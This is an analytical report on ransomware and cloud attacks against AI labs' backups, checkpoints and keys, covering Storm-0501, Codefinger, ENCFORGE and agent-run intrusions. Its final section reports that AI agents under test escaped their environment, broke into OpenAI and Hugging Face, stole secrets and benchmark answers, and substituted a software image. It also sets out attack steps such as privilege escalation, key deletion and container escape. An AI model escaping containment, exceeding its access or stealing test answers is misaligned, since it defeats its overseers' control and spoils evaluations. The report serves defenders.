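The available numbers on how often ransomware intruders attack backups come from surveys, and most of the sponsors sell backup products. Mandiant does not give the share for its own ransomware investigations, and CYFIRMA's *Tracking Ransomware* (2026) calls backup infrastructure a primary target but gives no figure.

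Veeam, which sells backup software, based its *2025 Ransomware Trends and Proactive Strategies* (2025) on data from 1,300 organisations. According to Computer Weekly, 89 per cent of attacks targeted the victim's backup repository, and in these attacks a third of the repositories were "modified or deleted". Object First's *Summary of the Veeam Ransomware Trends Report 2025* gives the 89 per cent as a share of organisations. These measures differ because an organisation attacked five times might count towards the second even if only one attack targeted its backups. The one-third figure is a share of repositories, so we can't use it to work out how many victims lost everything.

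Rubrik, another backup company, found that attackers succeeded more often. In its survey, 74 per cent of respondents said that attackers had partially compromised their backup and recovery systems, and 35 per cent said that the compromise was complete. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so the groups must overlap. Sivesind (2025) reports in *The Distributed Crisis* that Rubrik surveyed more than 1,600 security and IT leaders, but it is unclear whether the percentages refer to all of them or only to ransomware victims.

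Attackers were already targeting backups before 2025. Rubrik's survey on 2022, summarised in Digitalisation World's *93% of organizations report significant issues with their backup and recovery solutions*, found that nine in ten organisations had seen attempts on their backups and 73 per cent of these were partially successful. The bases may differ, but these figures give little support to the "systemic shift" that Mandiant says it observed in 2025.

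*The Ransomware Reality* (Brown, 2025), which the backup company Cohesity distributes, surveyed 400 IT professionals in North America about how attackers had got in. Backup infrastructure was named as an initial point of compromise by 30 per cent, and an old backup copy that brought the infection back by 24 per cent. Respondents named almost three initial points on average (the answers add up to 277 per cent), which may partly reflect repeated attacks. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how any one attack began.

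Recovery rates are an indirect check on these claims. The largest sample is in Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026). Sophos mainly sells security products rather than backup. StorageNewsletter's *Veeam Report Reveals a Market-Wide Shift From Recovery Confidence to Proven Data* summarises a newer Veeam survey, in which 90 per cent of organisations were confident they could recover from an attack.

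| Survey | Sample | What victims recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos, 2026 | 2,158 victims, of whom 1,214 had data encrypted | Of those with encrypted data, 66% used backups, 48% paid and 2% got nothing back |
| Veeam, 2026, in StorageNewsletter | More than 900 IT, security and risk leaders | 28% recovered all their data; the average was 72% of it |
| Omdia, 2026, in Lagonsin | 700 technology and business leaders | 39% recovered at least three-quarters of their data |
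| Brown, 2025 | 400 IT professionals | 1% recovered all their data; 45% recovered half or less |

The 1 per cent and 28 per cent figures probably measure different things. The surveys asked different people different questions, and nobody checked the answers against the victims' systems. The reported share of ransomware victims who paid varies just as widely, and Rubrik puts it at 86 per cent.

Sophos' figures show that many victims still have usable backups after an attack, but that backups are often not enough. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 2 per cent got nothing back, so at least 16 per cent must have both used backups and paid the ransom. Some of them may have paid to keep stolen data private.

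The share using backups fell from 73 per cent in Sophos' 2022 survey to 54 per cent in 2025, then rose to 66 per cent. More effective attacks on backups could explain the fall but not the later rise, which Sophos attributes to renewed investment.

Together, the surveys suggest that attackers try to reach the backups in most serious attacks and leave the victim without usable ones in perhaps a third. That third is a rough guess that fits Rubrik's 35 per cent and the 34 per cent in Sophos' survey who did not use backups, but Sophos' figure must include companies that had no backups to begin with.

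Figures for the share of data recovered can be especially misleading for an AI lab. A company that gets back 72 per cent of its documents can use all the documents it recovered, but a checkpoint needs all its parts. If each checkpoint consists of 1,000 files and a lab recovers 99.9 per cent of its files, with the losses scattered at random, the chance that any given checkpoint is complete is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If the lab recovers 99 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

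Intruders tend to delete or encrypt whole volumes, so real losses are rarely scattered evenly. If each checkpoint is on a single volume, losing a tenth of the volumes means losing about a tenth of the checkpoints. If the storage system spreads every checkpoint over all the volumes, the same attack could damage them all. The lab could still serve users from a checkpoint that had lost only part of its optimizer state, and it could recompute a missing 16-bit copy of the weights from the 32-bit master copy.

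## Storm-0501 and Codefinger: attacks on data held in the cloud

AI labs keep much of their data in cloud object storage. Amazon Web Services (AWS) stores objects in buckets, and Microsoft's Azure stores them in containers inside a storage account. A program with a valid login sends requests to store, copy or delete objects, and the provider's machines carry them out, so the customer never handles the disks directly.

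An intruder who wants to encrypt an office server has to get ransomware onto it and past the security software. In the cloud, an intruder with enough permissions can ask the provider to delete or encrypt the data. Stealing a lab's full checkpoints could take many days because the files are so large, but deleting the storage account that holds them can take a single request.

Microsoft has described an attack of this kind on a large company with several subsidiaries, and the security company Halcyon has described attacks on two software developers. None of the victims was an AI lab, but they used the same sort of storage as a lab.

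### How Storm-0501 took over the cloud account

Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that attacked American school districts in 2021 and healthcare organisations in 2023. Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes one of the group's later attacks, on a company whose subsidiaries each had their own Active Directory domain. These domains trusted one another's logins. The company also had several Entra ID tenants. Synchronisation servers copied accounts and password changes from the Active Directory domains to the cloud.

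Microsoft's account begins after the intruders had become administrators of one office domain. They copied password hashes and tried to log in to the cloud as several privileged users, but failed because Entra ID required a second proof of identity. They then moved through the connected domains to another synchronisation server, which served a different tenant. There they found a service account with the role of Global Administrator, the most powerful in Entra ID.

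The intruders reset this account's password in the office directory, and the synchronisation server copied the new password to the cloud as usual. Nobody had registered a second proof of identity for the account, so the intruders could register their own when they logged in. The company also accepted such logins only from computers enrolled in both directories, so the intruders tried one machine after another until one qualified.

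A Global Administrator manages identities and doesn't automatically have access to stored data, but can take control of access rights in every Azure subscription (the unit in which customers group and pay for cloud resources) in the tenant. The intruders did this and made themselves Owner of every subscription. They also registered a tenant of their own as a trusted source of logins, which let them sign in as almost any user and would have kept working even if the victim had changed its passwords.

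An approval service like OpenAI's AccessManager may not limit a Global Administrator, because that role's power to take over subscriptions comes from Azure, not from the lab's software.

### What the intruders deleted and what they could not

The intruders used the Owner role to search Azure for valuable data, backups and the settings that protected them. They opened storage accounts to the internet, took the access keys and copied the data to their own servers.

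Then they deleted snapshots of virtual machines' disks, restore points (which also record how a machine was configured), groups of backups in the recovery vault, and storage accounts. In all the Storm-0501 attacks on Azure that Microsoft investigated, the group concentrated on storage accounts and deleted as many as it could.

Some of the deletions failed because resource locks and immutability policies protected the data. A resource lock blocks the deletion of a cloud resource, mainly to prevent accidents, and an immutability policy is Azure's version of immutable storage. The intruders removed several of these locks and policies, then deleted the data they had protected.

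They could not remove every policy, so they encrypted the remaining data with a new key they had created in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's key management system, and then deleted the key. This should not have worked for long, because by default Azure lets customers restore a deleted key for 90 days. The intruders then used an employee's account to demand a ransom over Microsoft Teams.

The case is strong evidence of what an Owner can destroy. We can learn little from it about how long a recovery takes, because Microsoft doesn't report how much data the company lost for good or whether it paid.

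### Codefinger and the provider's own encryption

The Codefinger attackers needed much less access. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, first warned its customers in December 2024 in its *AWS S3 Encryption Ransomware Threat Bulletin* (2024), and published a fuller account a month later in *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025). The attackers used AWS access keys (the credentials programs use to log in) that had leaked or become public. The keys let them read and write objects in S3, Amazon's object storage.

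S3 normally encrypts objects with keys that AWS stores. Customers who prefer to keep the keys themselves can use server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C). The customer sends an encryption key with the request, and AWS encrypts the object and discards the key. Anyone who wants to read the object later has to send the same key.

Codefinger generated its own encryption key, had AWS encrypt the victims' objects with it, and demanded money for the key. The attack required neither malware nor a flaw in AWS. AWS's logs contained only a code calculated from the key, and nobody can recover the key from that code. The attackers also set the objects to expire within seven days and left notes warning that they would end negotiations if the victim changed any permissions.

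AWS's reply, *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects*, confirms that attackers with valid credentials overwrote large numbers of objects with encrypted copies. AWS says the automatic defences it added stopped "a high percentage" of attempts, but it gives no number and admits that it can't reliably tell such requests from legitimate ones. It considers long-term access keys the root cause and advises customers to use temporary credentials, keep older versions and second copies of important data, and block SSE-C if they don't need it.

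Public evidence on Codefinger is limited. Halcyon's *Ransomware Operators Continue to Hone Techniques to Encrypt Data on the Cloud* reports only two known victims, both software developers that worked on AWS, and gives no information about who the attackers were. The increase AWS noticed suggests there were more attempts. Halcyon also describes the loss as permanent without the attackers' key, which is true of the overwritten object, but a victim with an older version or a separate copy would not need the key.

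In April 2026, fifteen months after Halcyon's public report, AWS began switching SSE-C off by default. The change covers all new buckets, and existing buckets in accounts that held no SSE-C objects (*Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice*, 2026). AWS introduced SSE-C in June 2014 and now says it has had no practical security benefit since that November, when Amazon launched its own key management service.

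The new default has two gaps. AWS left existing buckets unchanged if any bucket in the account contained an object encrypted with SSE-C. Objects encrypted by an attacker would presumably count, so a former victim may still be exposed unless it has blocked SSE-C itself. Also, according to AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*, anyone with permission to change a bucket's encryption settings can switch SSE-C back on. The change should therefore stop an intruder whose stolen key only allows reading and writing objects, but not one who has gained administrator access.

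### Losing data by losing a key

Storm-0501 and Codefinger both tried to make data unreadable by controlling its encryption key. A typical key is 256 bits long and has far too many possible values to guess. If a lab encrypts 1.4 PB of checkpoints under one key, whoever holds the only copy of that key decides whether anyone can read them.

Destroying a key makes every copy of the data encrypted under it unreadable. A lab might keep one copy of its weights near the GPUs, another in a different city and a third in a backup. If all three use the same key, losing it makes them all useless at once.

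Replacing the master key for cloud data can be very quick, however large the files are, because cloud services commonly use two layers of keys. They encrypt the data with one key, then encrypt that key with a master key in the key management system. To replace the master key, the service only has to encrypt the small data keys again. This may be how Storm-0501 could encrypt data that an immutability policy prevented anyone from overwriting, although Microsoft doesn't explain that step. Such a policy doesn't protect the key needed to read the data.

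An intruder could also delete the lab's own key instead of using a new one. Azure's 90-day delay helps here too, unless an administrator with the right permission purges the deleted key, which removes it at once. Microsoft therefore advises customers to switch on purge protection, which blocks purging until the 90 days are over.

A lab should encrypt its archive with a different key from the one it uses for training storage, and keep a copy of the archive key outside the cloud account. A thief could steal that copy, so the lab has to guard it as carefully as the weights.

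### Locks an administrator can lift and locks nobody can lift

Vendors call several settings "immutable", but these settings differ in the way that matters most during an attack. The table is based on AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* and Microsoft's Azure documentation.

| Setting | Who can remove it early |
|---|---|
| Azure resource lock | An Owner |
| Azure retention policy, unlocked | Anyone with permission to change the policy |
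| Azure retention policy, locked | Nobody |
| S3 governance mode | Anyone with a special bypass permission |
| S3 compliance mode | Nobody, including the root user |
| Legal hold, on either service | Anyone with permission to manage holds |

Even the root user, the most powerful login in an AWS account, can't shorten a lock in compliance mode. The only way to delete a locked object early is to delete the whole account, so a lab that relies on compliance mode should restrict who can close the account.

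Governance mode may protect less than the staff who set it up expect. Overriding it requires an extra instruction with the deletion request, but Amazon's web console includes this instruction by default. An administrator with the bypass permission, or an intruder using that administrator's login, can therefore delete a protected object in the console much like any other.

Azure retention policies start unlocked so that customers can test them, and Microsoft recommends locking them within about 24 hours. Once a policy is locked, the customer can extend the retention period but can't shorten it or delete the policy. The policies that Storm-0501 deleted must therefore have been unlocked. The victim had set up immutable storage but had apparently skipped the step that would have stopped an Owner from deleting the policies.

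Microsoft's documentation is confusing about whether an unlocked policy prevents deletion. The overview states that both locked and unlocked policies do, while *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* warns that unlocked policies do not protect against deletion. The overview seems to apply to single objects, and the warning to containers and whole storage accounts. Storm-0501 mostly deleted whole storage accounts, so the warning seems more relevant to its attacks.

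If nobody can lift a lock, a lab also can't delete data it locked by mistake. A lab that saves a 14 TB checkpoint every hour and locks each one for 30 days would have to pay for about 10 PB of storage that it can't clear. If it locks only one checkpoint a day, it needs 420 TB and would lose at most about a day of training in an attack, provided the newest locked copy is sound. Few labs would need to lock every checkpoint. The released models and the registry are small enough to lock for much longer.

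An intruder can also wait for the lock to expire. AWS addresses this with a variable lock, whose expiry date keeps moving forward while a hold is on and becomes fixed only when somebody releases the hold. With a duration of 30 days, the data stays locked for another 30 days after that, which gives the lab a month to notice the release.

Azure allows a container's locked policy only five extensions. A lab that expects a long recovery should choose a generous period at the start.

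### What soft delete, versioning and separate accounts would have saved

Soft delete keeps a deleted item for a set period so the customer can restore it. Versioning keeps the earlier version of an object when someone overwrites or deletes it. A separate account holds another copy under different logins. The two attacks would have gone differently against each of these protections.

Versioning would probably have saved the Codefinger victims' data, because it would have kept the readable version of each object after the attackers encrypted it. But at least some of the stolen credentials evidently allowed more than reading and writing, because the attackers could also set expiry rules. Customers use the same kind of rule to delete old versions, so these would have been safe only if the victims had also locked them.

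S3's Object Lock works with versioning, which can make an attack look worse than it is. If somebody deletes a locked object in the ordinary way, S3 reports success and adds a marker that hides the object from the normal listing. If somebody overwrites it, the listing shows the new version instead. A lab's bucket could look empty, or full of encrypted files, while every locked checkpoint is still there. Staff need to know this before they decide to pay a ransom or restart training.

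Versioning would have helped little against Storm-0501, because it keeps older versions in the same storage account as the current ones and the group deleted entire accounts. Soft delete for objects has the same weakness. Soft delete helped in this case because it also applied to the encryption keys.

A copy in a separate account could have saved the data in both cases. A second Azure subscription in the same tenant, however, would have been lost with the first, because the intruders became Owner of all the tenant's subscriptions. Even a second tenant is not enough if its administrators come from the same office directory. Storm-0501 failed to get into one tenant but reached another through the connected domains. Microsoft recommends that Global Administrators have cloud-only accounts with no link to the office directory.

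The connection between the training and archive accounts can also expose the backups. Mandiant's client lost both its local and cloud backups through one server. A lab can avoid this by having the archive account fetch new checkpoints from the training storage with a read-only login, so that the training environment holds no password for the archive. An intruder there could still put a damaged checkpoint where the archive will collect it, so the archive must keep older versions.

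### Cloud attacks of 2026

Attackers followed similar routes in 2026, though not always to destroy data. In May, Microsoft described a group it calls Storm-2949. @IT's *攻撃者はEntra IDから本番Azureへどう到達した？* (2026) reports that the group posed as IT staff, persuaded employees to approve a login request, and then replaced the employees' second login factor with its own. It then moved from Entra ID to Azure storage and Key Vault, where it took passwords and large amounts of data. The article describes theft and no mass deletion, but an intruder who controls a key vault could generally delete its keys too.

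In July, the security company Sygnia reported that a lone attacker had used AI to take over much of a company's AWS environment in 72 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*. Express Computer's *AI supercharges cloud attacks* adds that the attacker encrypted nothing and instead used the threat of disrupting or destroying services for extortion.

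The closest match to Storm-0501 came in September. In *Storm-3168*, Weizman and Mudi (2026) describe an attack on Azure by a group that other researchers call JADEPUFFER. The intruders used two service principals (accounts for programs). Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that one spent about 15.5 hours exploring the victim's cloud, while the other made more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes. Most of those attempts succeeded, and the second service principal also deleted a key vault. Microsoft concluded from the timing and the division of tasks that the attack was automated.

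The intruders also attacked backup and recovery systems, according to Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure*. An employee had posted the credentials of one of the two accounts in a public discussion on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The employee later edited the post, but the old text remained in the post's edit history. Microsoft could not determine whether the attackers had found the credentials there.

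Resource locks stopped some of the deletions, although Storm-0501 had removed such locks a year earlier. The difference is probably that Storm-0501 had the Owner role, while the account in this attack had the Contributor role, which normally allows deleting resources but not their locks. So a lock that an administrator can remove is still worth having against a stolen program account, as long as the program doesn't have administrator rights.

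Most security teams need more than seven minutes to read an alert, decide it is genuine and shut off an account. The 15 hours of exploration offered a better chance to stop the attack. A lab could automatically block a program account that suddenly lists storage it has never used. If the lab misses that warning, how much data survives will depend almost entirely on the locks and separate copies it set up beforehand.

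## ENCFORGE: ransomware written to encrypt model files

In July 2026, the cloud-security company Sysdig reported two attacks by an operator it called JADEPUFFER, the group that went on to delete Azure storage accounts in September. In one attack, JADEPUFFER used a new ransomware program, ENCFORGE, whose list of target files includes the common formats for model weights, checkpoints and training data. Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, describes it in *JADEPUFFER evolves* (2026) as ransomware designed for AI environments.

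This is the best public evidence so far that criminals want to attack model files. It is much weaker evidence that they have destroyed any, because the server they attacked was almost certainly a decoy.

### From an exposed server to the whole machine

Both attacks began on the same server, which ran Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications with language models. Older versions of Langflow have a flaw that lets anyone on the internet run code on the server without logging in. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had warned in May 2025 that attackers were exploiting this flaw. Langflow servers are attractive to attackers because they often hold keys to cloud accounts, databases and AI services.

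Clark's first report, *JADEPUFFER* (2026), describes how the operator searched the server for such keys and then attacked a separate database server, for which it already had the administrator password. The operator encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the originals and then deleted whole databases. The code displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so paying the ransom would probably have been useless.

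JADEPUFFER also found an object store that held backups and machine-learning files, but it went for the files most likely to contain passwords.

It returned some days later with ENCFORGE. Langflow ran in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine while sharing the machine's operating system. Docker, the software that starts containers, receives commands through the Docker socket. Anyone who can use this socket can start a container with full access to the host machine. Langflow's container had access to the socket, though Langflow doesn't need it.

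The operator first tried and failed to download ENCFORGE into the container. In less than five and a half minutes, it wrote and corrected six scripts, until one of them gave it control of the host. The last script started ENCFORGE in a mode that only scans for files, then launched the encryption and counted the locked files.

Clark doesn't publish the count. He also doesn't explain how ENCFORGE got into the container. The operator had found it missing there, yet its last script copied the program from the container to the host. Sysdig's own sample came from the attacker's server rather than the container. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), Clark said only that the operator "tried to run" the ransomware on the host. It is therefore unclear whether ENCFORGE encrypted anything.

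### Why the victim cannot decrypt the files

ENCFORGE encrypts files with AES, a standard cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. A victim who found this key on the machine could decrypt the files, so the program encrypts the key with a second cipher, RSA, which uses a pair of keys. The program contains the public key, which can only encrypt. The attacker keeps the private key, which is needed to decrypt the AES key.

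ENCFORGE deletes itself when it finishes, leaving the victim with only the encrypted copy of the AES key. Nobody knows a practical way to break either cipher at these key lengths. The victim therefore needs the attacker's private key or another copy of the files, unless the program contains a mistake or somebody captured the AES key from memory while it was running.

ENCFORGE encrypts only selected regions of each file to save time. Much of a large checkpoint may stay readable, but a model with gaps throughout its weights won't work. An engineer could perhaps fill some of the gaps if the 16-bit weights and the 32-bit master copy had lost different parts. Clark doesn't say how much of each file the program encrypts.

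In the ransom note, the attackers threaten to delete the private key if the victim doesn't write to them within seven days. The note doesn't state a price, so Clark's warning that a ransom could cost millions of dollars doesn't come from it.

### How far ENCFORGE is aimed at AI

ENCFORGE looks for files with about 180 extensions. Clark lists 22 of them as formats for models, datasets and search indexes, and on the podcast he put the number specific to AI at 20 to 30. Some of the 22 are common in all kinds of data analysis. The full list also includes Apple office documents and password stores, and the program has code for closing Outlook and Word on Windows. It looks more like a general encryption program with a good list of AI formats than one made only for AI companies.

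The program's help text is better evidence of intent. It explains how to add file types, using as examples LoRA adapters (small files that modify an existing model) and an old format for model weights. An author with no interest in AI is unlikely to have chosen these. Clark suspects that the operator used an AI system to write ENCFORGE. If so, the system might have come up with the examples, but somebody probably still had to ask it to target AI files.

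A company can replace some of these files much more easily than others, even if it has no backup:

| Files on the list | What they hold | How to replace them without a backup |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch checkpoints, SafeTensors | Weights, sometimes with the optimizer state | Download a public model again; retrain a private one |
| GGUF | Weights, usually compressed to run on ordinary computers | Convert the original weights again |
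| FAISS | An index for finding similar texts or images | Recompute it from the texts or images |
| Parquet, Arrow, TFRecord | Datasets for training or evaluation | Collect and prepare the data again |

In SC Media's *JADEPUFFER agentic ransomware returns, targets AI assets with ENCFORGE payload*, Diana Kelley, security chief at the AI security company Noma Security, sees a shift in what attackers want. She argues that they go after whatever a business values most, because it will pay to get that back. This is plausible, but one program is weak evidence of a trend. A lot of ordinary ransomware encrypts every file except those the computer needs to start, so it would also lock any model it found. ENCFORGE adds evidence that at least one criminal thought about model files beforehand.

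### A decoy server and a single source

Sysdig has not said outright whether the Langflow server was a honeypot, a decoy computer that researchers put online to watch attackers. Clark's first report calls the database server a victim's production system but doesn't describe the Langflow server that way. It says a file the operator took ended up "inside the jail" and in a log of captured items, which is how researchers talk about honeypots.

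On the podcast, Clark said his team had planted text on the system and confirmed that no models were accessible from it. Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that Sysdig ran Langflow honeypots in March. The server still had the same flaw when JADEPUFFER returned, although Clark says Sysdig had already published its report on the first break-in. Leaving the flaw open is normal for a decoy but would be very careless for a real company.

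ENCFORGE therefore probably destroyed nobody's model. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Sysdig reported one session, named no organisation, gave no number of victims and had not answered the magazine's questions by publication. The OECD's incident register entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* (2026), nevertheless records the encryption of model files and "significant financial and operational harm". An AI system wrote that summary, and Clark's report doesn't support it. A count of attacks on AI companies based on such registers would include this one as a loss.

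Nearly everything else about the two attacks also comes from Sysdig, as the security company WatchGuard notes on its tracker page *Ransomware*. The Decoder pointed out after the first attack that no victim, police force or other security firm had confirmed it, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. Sysdig published the program's digital fingerprints and a rule for recognising it, so other firms that obtain a copy can check what it does, though not what happened on the server.

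Clark attributes both attacks to the same operator mainly because both ransom notes give the same e-mail address. An imitator could have copied the e-mail address from his first report, but both attacks also came from the same internet address, which is harder to fake, so he is probably right. Microsoft's report on the September attack gives some independent evidence that the group exists, but none about what ENCFORGE did in July.

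No later ENCFORGE attack seems to have become public. In November 2026, the security company Bitdefender described a ransomware attack on European schools that was partly the work of an AI agent (Baciu, *3AM Hits European Schools*). That case supports Sysdig's claim that criminals now use agents for ransomware, but it is little evidence of whether they look for models.

### The AI agent and the person behind it

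Sysdig judges that a language model carried out both attacks. Its most direct evidence is that the operator read text planted by Clark's team and went to the resource location it contained. The team had hidden the location in ordinary sentences, sometimes in a rare language, so that no simple search program could extract it. The operator also corrected a failed login within 31 seconds by sending 15 lines of new code, which is too fast for a person.

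The first attack still needed a person, despite headlines about an attack without humans. Clark told the news site CyberScoop that a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers and supplied the database password, according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thinks this person was an amateur, since nobody made sure to keep the decryption key (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*).

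The agent mainly gives defenders less time to respond. When a download failed, JADEPUFFER found another route in minutes, while a person might have given up or come back the next day. But Clark estimates that the agent also sent 600 to 800 pieces of code in the first attack, many of them useless, and each gave the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

### Can an encrypted model be restored?

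A company can restore encrypted models if it has another copy. Clark's report states that it can't, but later explains that restoring a backup returns the company to the date of that backup, and recommends offline or immutable copies. Clark is referring to the loss of work done since the last copy.

That gap is a serious problem for a training run in progress, where weeks of work may exist only in recent checkpoints. It matters much less for a finished model, because its weights no longer change and a year-old copy is still complete. In this respect, finished models are easier to protect than the business files Clark compares them to, such as a company database that can be out of date an hour after the backup. Many finished models are also small. The 16-bit weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

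Clark's warning about what companies store together is more convincing. If several versions of a model are in one shared folder, a single run of ENCFORGE can encrypt them all. If the training data is there too, the company has to reconstruct it before retraining anything. Kelley's list of what companies should be able to recover is longer and more useful to a lab, because it includes evaluation data, model registries and records of where a model came from.

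### What the $75,000 to $500,000 covers

Clark estimates that rebuilding a "representative enterprise-ready, fine-tuned model" costs between $75,000 and $500,000. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a company's own data, which takes far less computing than making the original model. The estimate includes rented GPUs for several training runs and engineers' working hours. It doesn't include reconstructing lost data, and Clark doesn't give the number of runs, GPUs or hours behind it.

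The estimate may be too high for many companies that still have their data and training code. Clark explains that a single run is fairly cheap and most of the cost comes from experiments and the people who manage them. A company that has lost only the model already knows which experiment worked, so it can repeat that run and test the result without paying again for the failed experiments.

For a large model trained from scratch, the estimate is far too low. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, $500,000 would pay for less than 16 hours on 16,000 GPUs, the number Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, even with nothing spent on engineers. At the same rate, the 54 days of that training run covered by Meta's published failure data would cost about $41 million. On the podcast, Clark described $500,000 as a cautious figure for a "medium model" and said a bigger company could lose much more.

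The estimate is therefore of little use to a frontier lab, which trains the most capable models from scratch. Such a lab would also wait months for a replacement, which would not be quite the same model.

### What could happen at a frontier lab

An exposed Langflow server is unlikely to lead intruders to a frontier lab's main archive. A researcher might set one up for a demonstration and forget it, but would have no obvious reason to connect it to the archive. The intruders would also need credentials for the archive, and if they found any on the server, they could well do more damage with those than with ENCFORGE.

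Clark advises companies to update Langflow to version 1.3.0 or later, which closes the flaw JADEPUFFER used. The Hacker News recommends at least 1.9.1, because CISA has since listed two more flaws that attackers exploit. It adds that updating doesn't invalidate stolen keys, so the owner has to replace those too.

Shared storage is the part of the case most relevant to a lab. ENCFORGE has no code for using a network or a cloud service, but it can reach a shared file system that the host has mounted, because the mounted system looks like an ordinary folder. Training machines commonly have write access to such storage so that they can save checkpoints. If a lab keeps its old checkpoints on the same file system, as ByteDance does, ransomware on one training machine might be able to encrypt years of work.

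File permissions on the training machine wouldn't prevent this. Clark recommends using them to keep a web application away from the weights, but JADEPUFFER went on to take control of the host, which lets an intruder override the host's permissions. The storage system itself has to block the change, for instance by letting training machines add new checkpoints but not alter finished ones.

Snapshots on the storage system would also survive ENCFORGE, as long as the intruder has no administrator login there. The program contains code to delete Windows' built-in recovery copies, but that code has no effect on a Linux server or on snapshots kept elsewhere.

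The size of the files gives a lab some time. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, one machine would need about 31 hours to rewrite 100 full checkpoints of a trillion-weight model (1.4 PB in total), or about three hours if ENCFORGE encrypted only a tenth of each file. ENCFORGE renames checkpoint files to end in ".locked", and an automatic alarm could detect thousands of such changes much sooner. But an intruder who controls many machines can finish faster by dividing the work among them.

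The move from container to host also shows that GPU servers without a hypervisor are vulnerable at the host, because whoever controls the host controls all its containers, much as whoever controls a hypervisor controls its virtual machines. A Kubernetes administrator can usually start a container with full access to the host on any machine in the cluster, so an intruder with that login could take over hosts without a Docker socket. Labs therefore have to protect the orchestrator's administrator accounts as strictly as other companies protect their hypervisors.

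## The July 2026 intrusions at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill left their test environment and broke into OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company whose public hub holds millions of AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to the test. Neither company has reported losing an archive, a checkpoint or a backup.

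This was therefore not a case of recovery denial, but the agents did gain administrator rights at a frontier lab and at the hub from which much of the AI industry downloads its models. Like ransomware victims, both companies had to remove the agents, rebuild machines, replace credentials and work out what had changed. They have published far more about it than ransomware victims usually do.

Most of the figures come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the report's key findings, but OpenAI's lawyers had hired it. Hugging Face published a short disclosure on 16 July and a detailed timeline on 27 July. A summary of that timeline, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), notes that no outside forensic team had yet confirmed the timeline.

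### What the agents reached

The agents entered Hugging Face through the servers that process the datasets people upload. They ran their own code on 41 of these production servers, and OpenAI says they gained root access (full control of a machine) on at least one. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline describes a group of agent-controlled containers that ran on eleven machines and restarted themselves, so staff could not have removed the agents just by deleting containers.

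An October roundup by the security organisation OWASP also gives the figure of 41, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* (2026). OWASP probably took the number from OpenAI, so the roundup does not independently confirm it.

From the dataset servers, the agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and messaging system, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services. They downloaded four private code repositories.

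They also found what they were looking for. Hugging Face confirmed access to five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking skill. OpenAI reports that the agents took a private CyberGym archive of 16 MB and put an encrypted copy in a public dataset. They also downloaded a private CyberGym file of 731 MB from a user's account. (A later section considers what the leak means for the tests.)

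The theft of the larger file is hard to reconcile with the July accounts. Rob Lee, who co-wrote an early post-mortem, reported for the training organisation SANS that, according to Hugging Face, no user data had been taken. Hugging Face may not have counted test material as user data, or may not yet have known about the download. Either way, a user who relied on the July accounts would have had to revise their view a month later.

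Inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 secrets from the company's cloud secret store on 19 July. These included master keys for the package server, which supplies research machines with software, and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents also became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster.

Read access, write access and proven change are different things, and the companies' findings look quite different when they are kept apart:

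| System | What the agents read | What they could change | What they are known to have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's dataset servers | Settings, credentials, some rows of private datasets | Programs on 41 servers | They ran their own programs |
| Hugging Face's clusters | Stored credentials | Containers, some with full access to the host | They created containers |
| Hugging Face's source code | Four private repositories | Code in at least one repository | One branch and one draft change, which nobody merged |
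| Hugging Face's dataset database | Some of its contents | Not reported | Nothing, as far as Hugging Face found |
| The public hub | Public material | Whatever 14 leaked user tokens allowed | They uploaded datasets to pass commands and store stolen data |
| OpenAI's secret store | 956 secrets | Not reported | Nothing reported |
| OpenAI's package server and research cluster | Keys and settings | Almost anything, as administrators | They created accounts and containers and substituted one software image |

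The package server kept copies of software images that test machines used. The agents replaced one of these copies with their own version under the same trusted name. Any machine that requested the original would have received the agents' version, but OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. The substitution is the closest thing in either report to an altered checkpoint. A checkpoint store that looks up files by name without checking their contents could deliver an altered model in the same way.

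### How Hugging Face removed the agents and rebuilt

The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers happened at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. The intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems lasted a little over 57 hours, shorter than the nine-day median Mandiant found for ransomware.

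Several monitoring tools had raised alerts over the weekend. According to noze, nobody had connected them because they were not given the high priority they should have had. A system that uses language models to sort alerts eventually linked them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious alert reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

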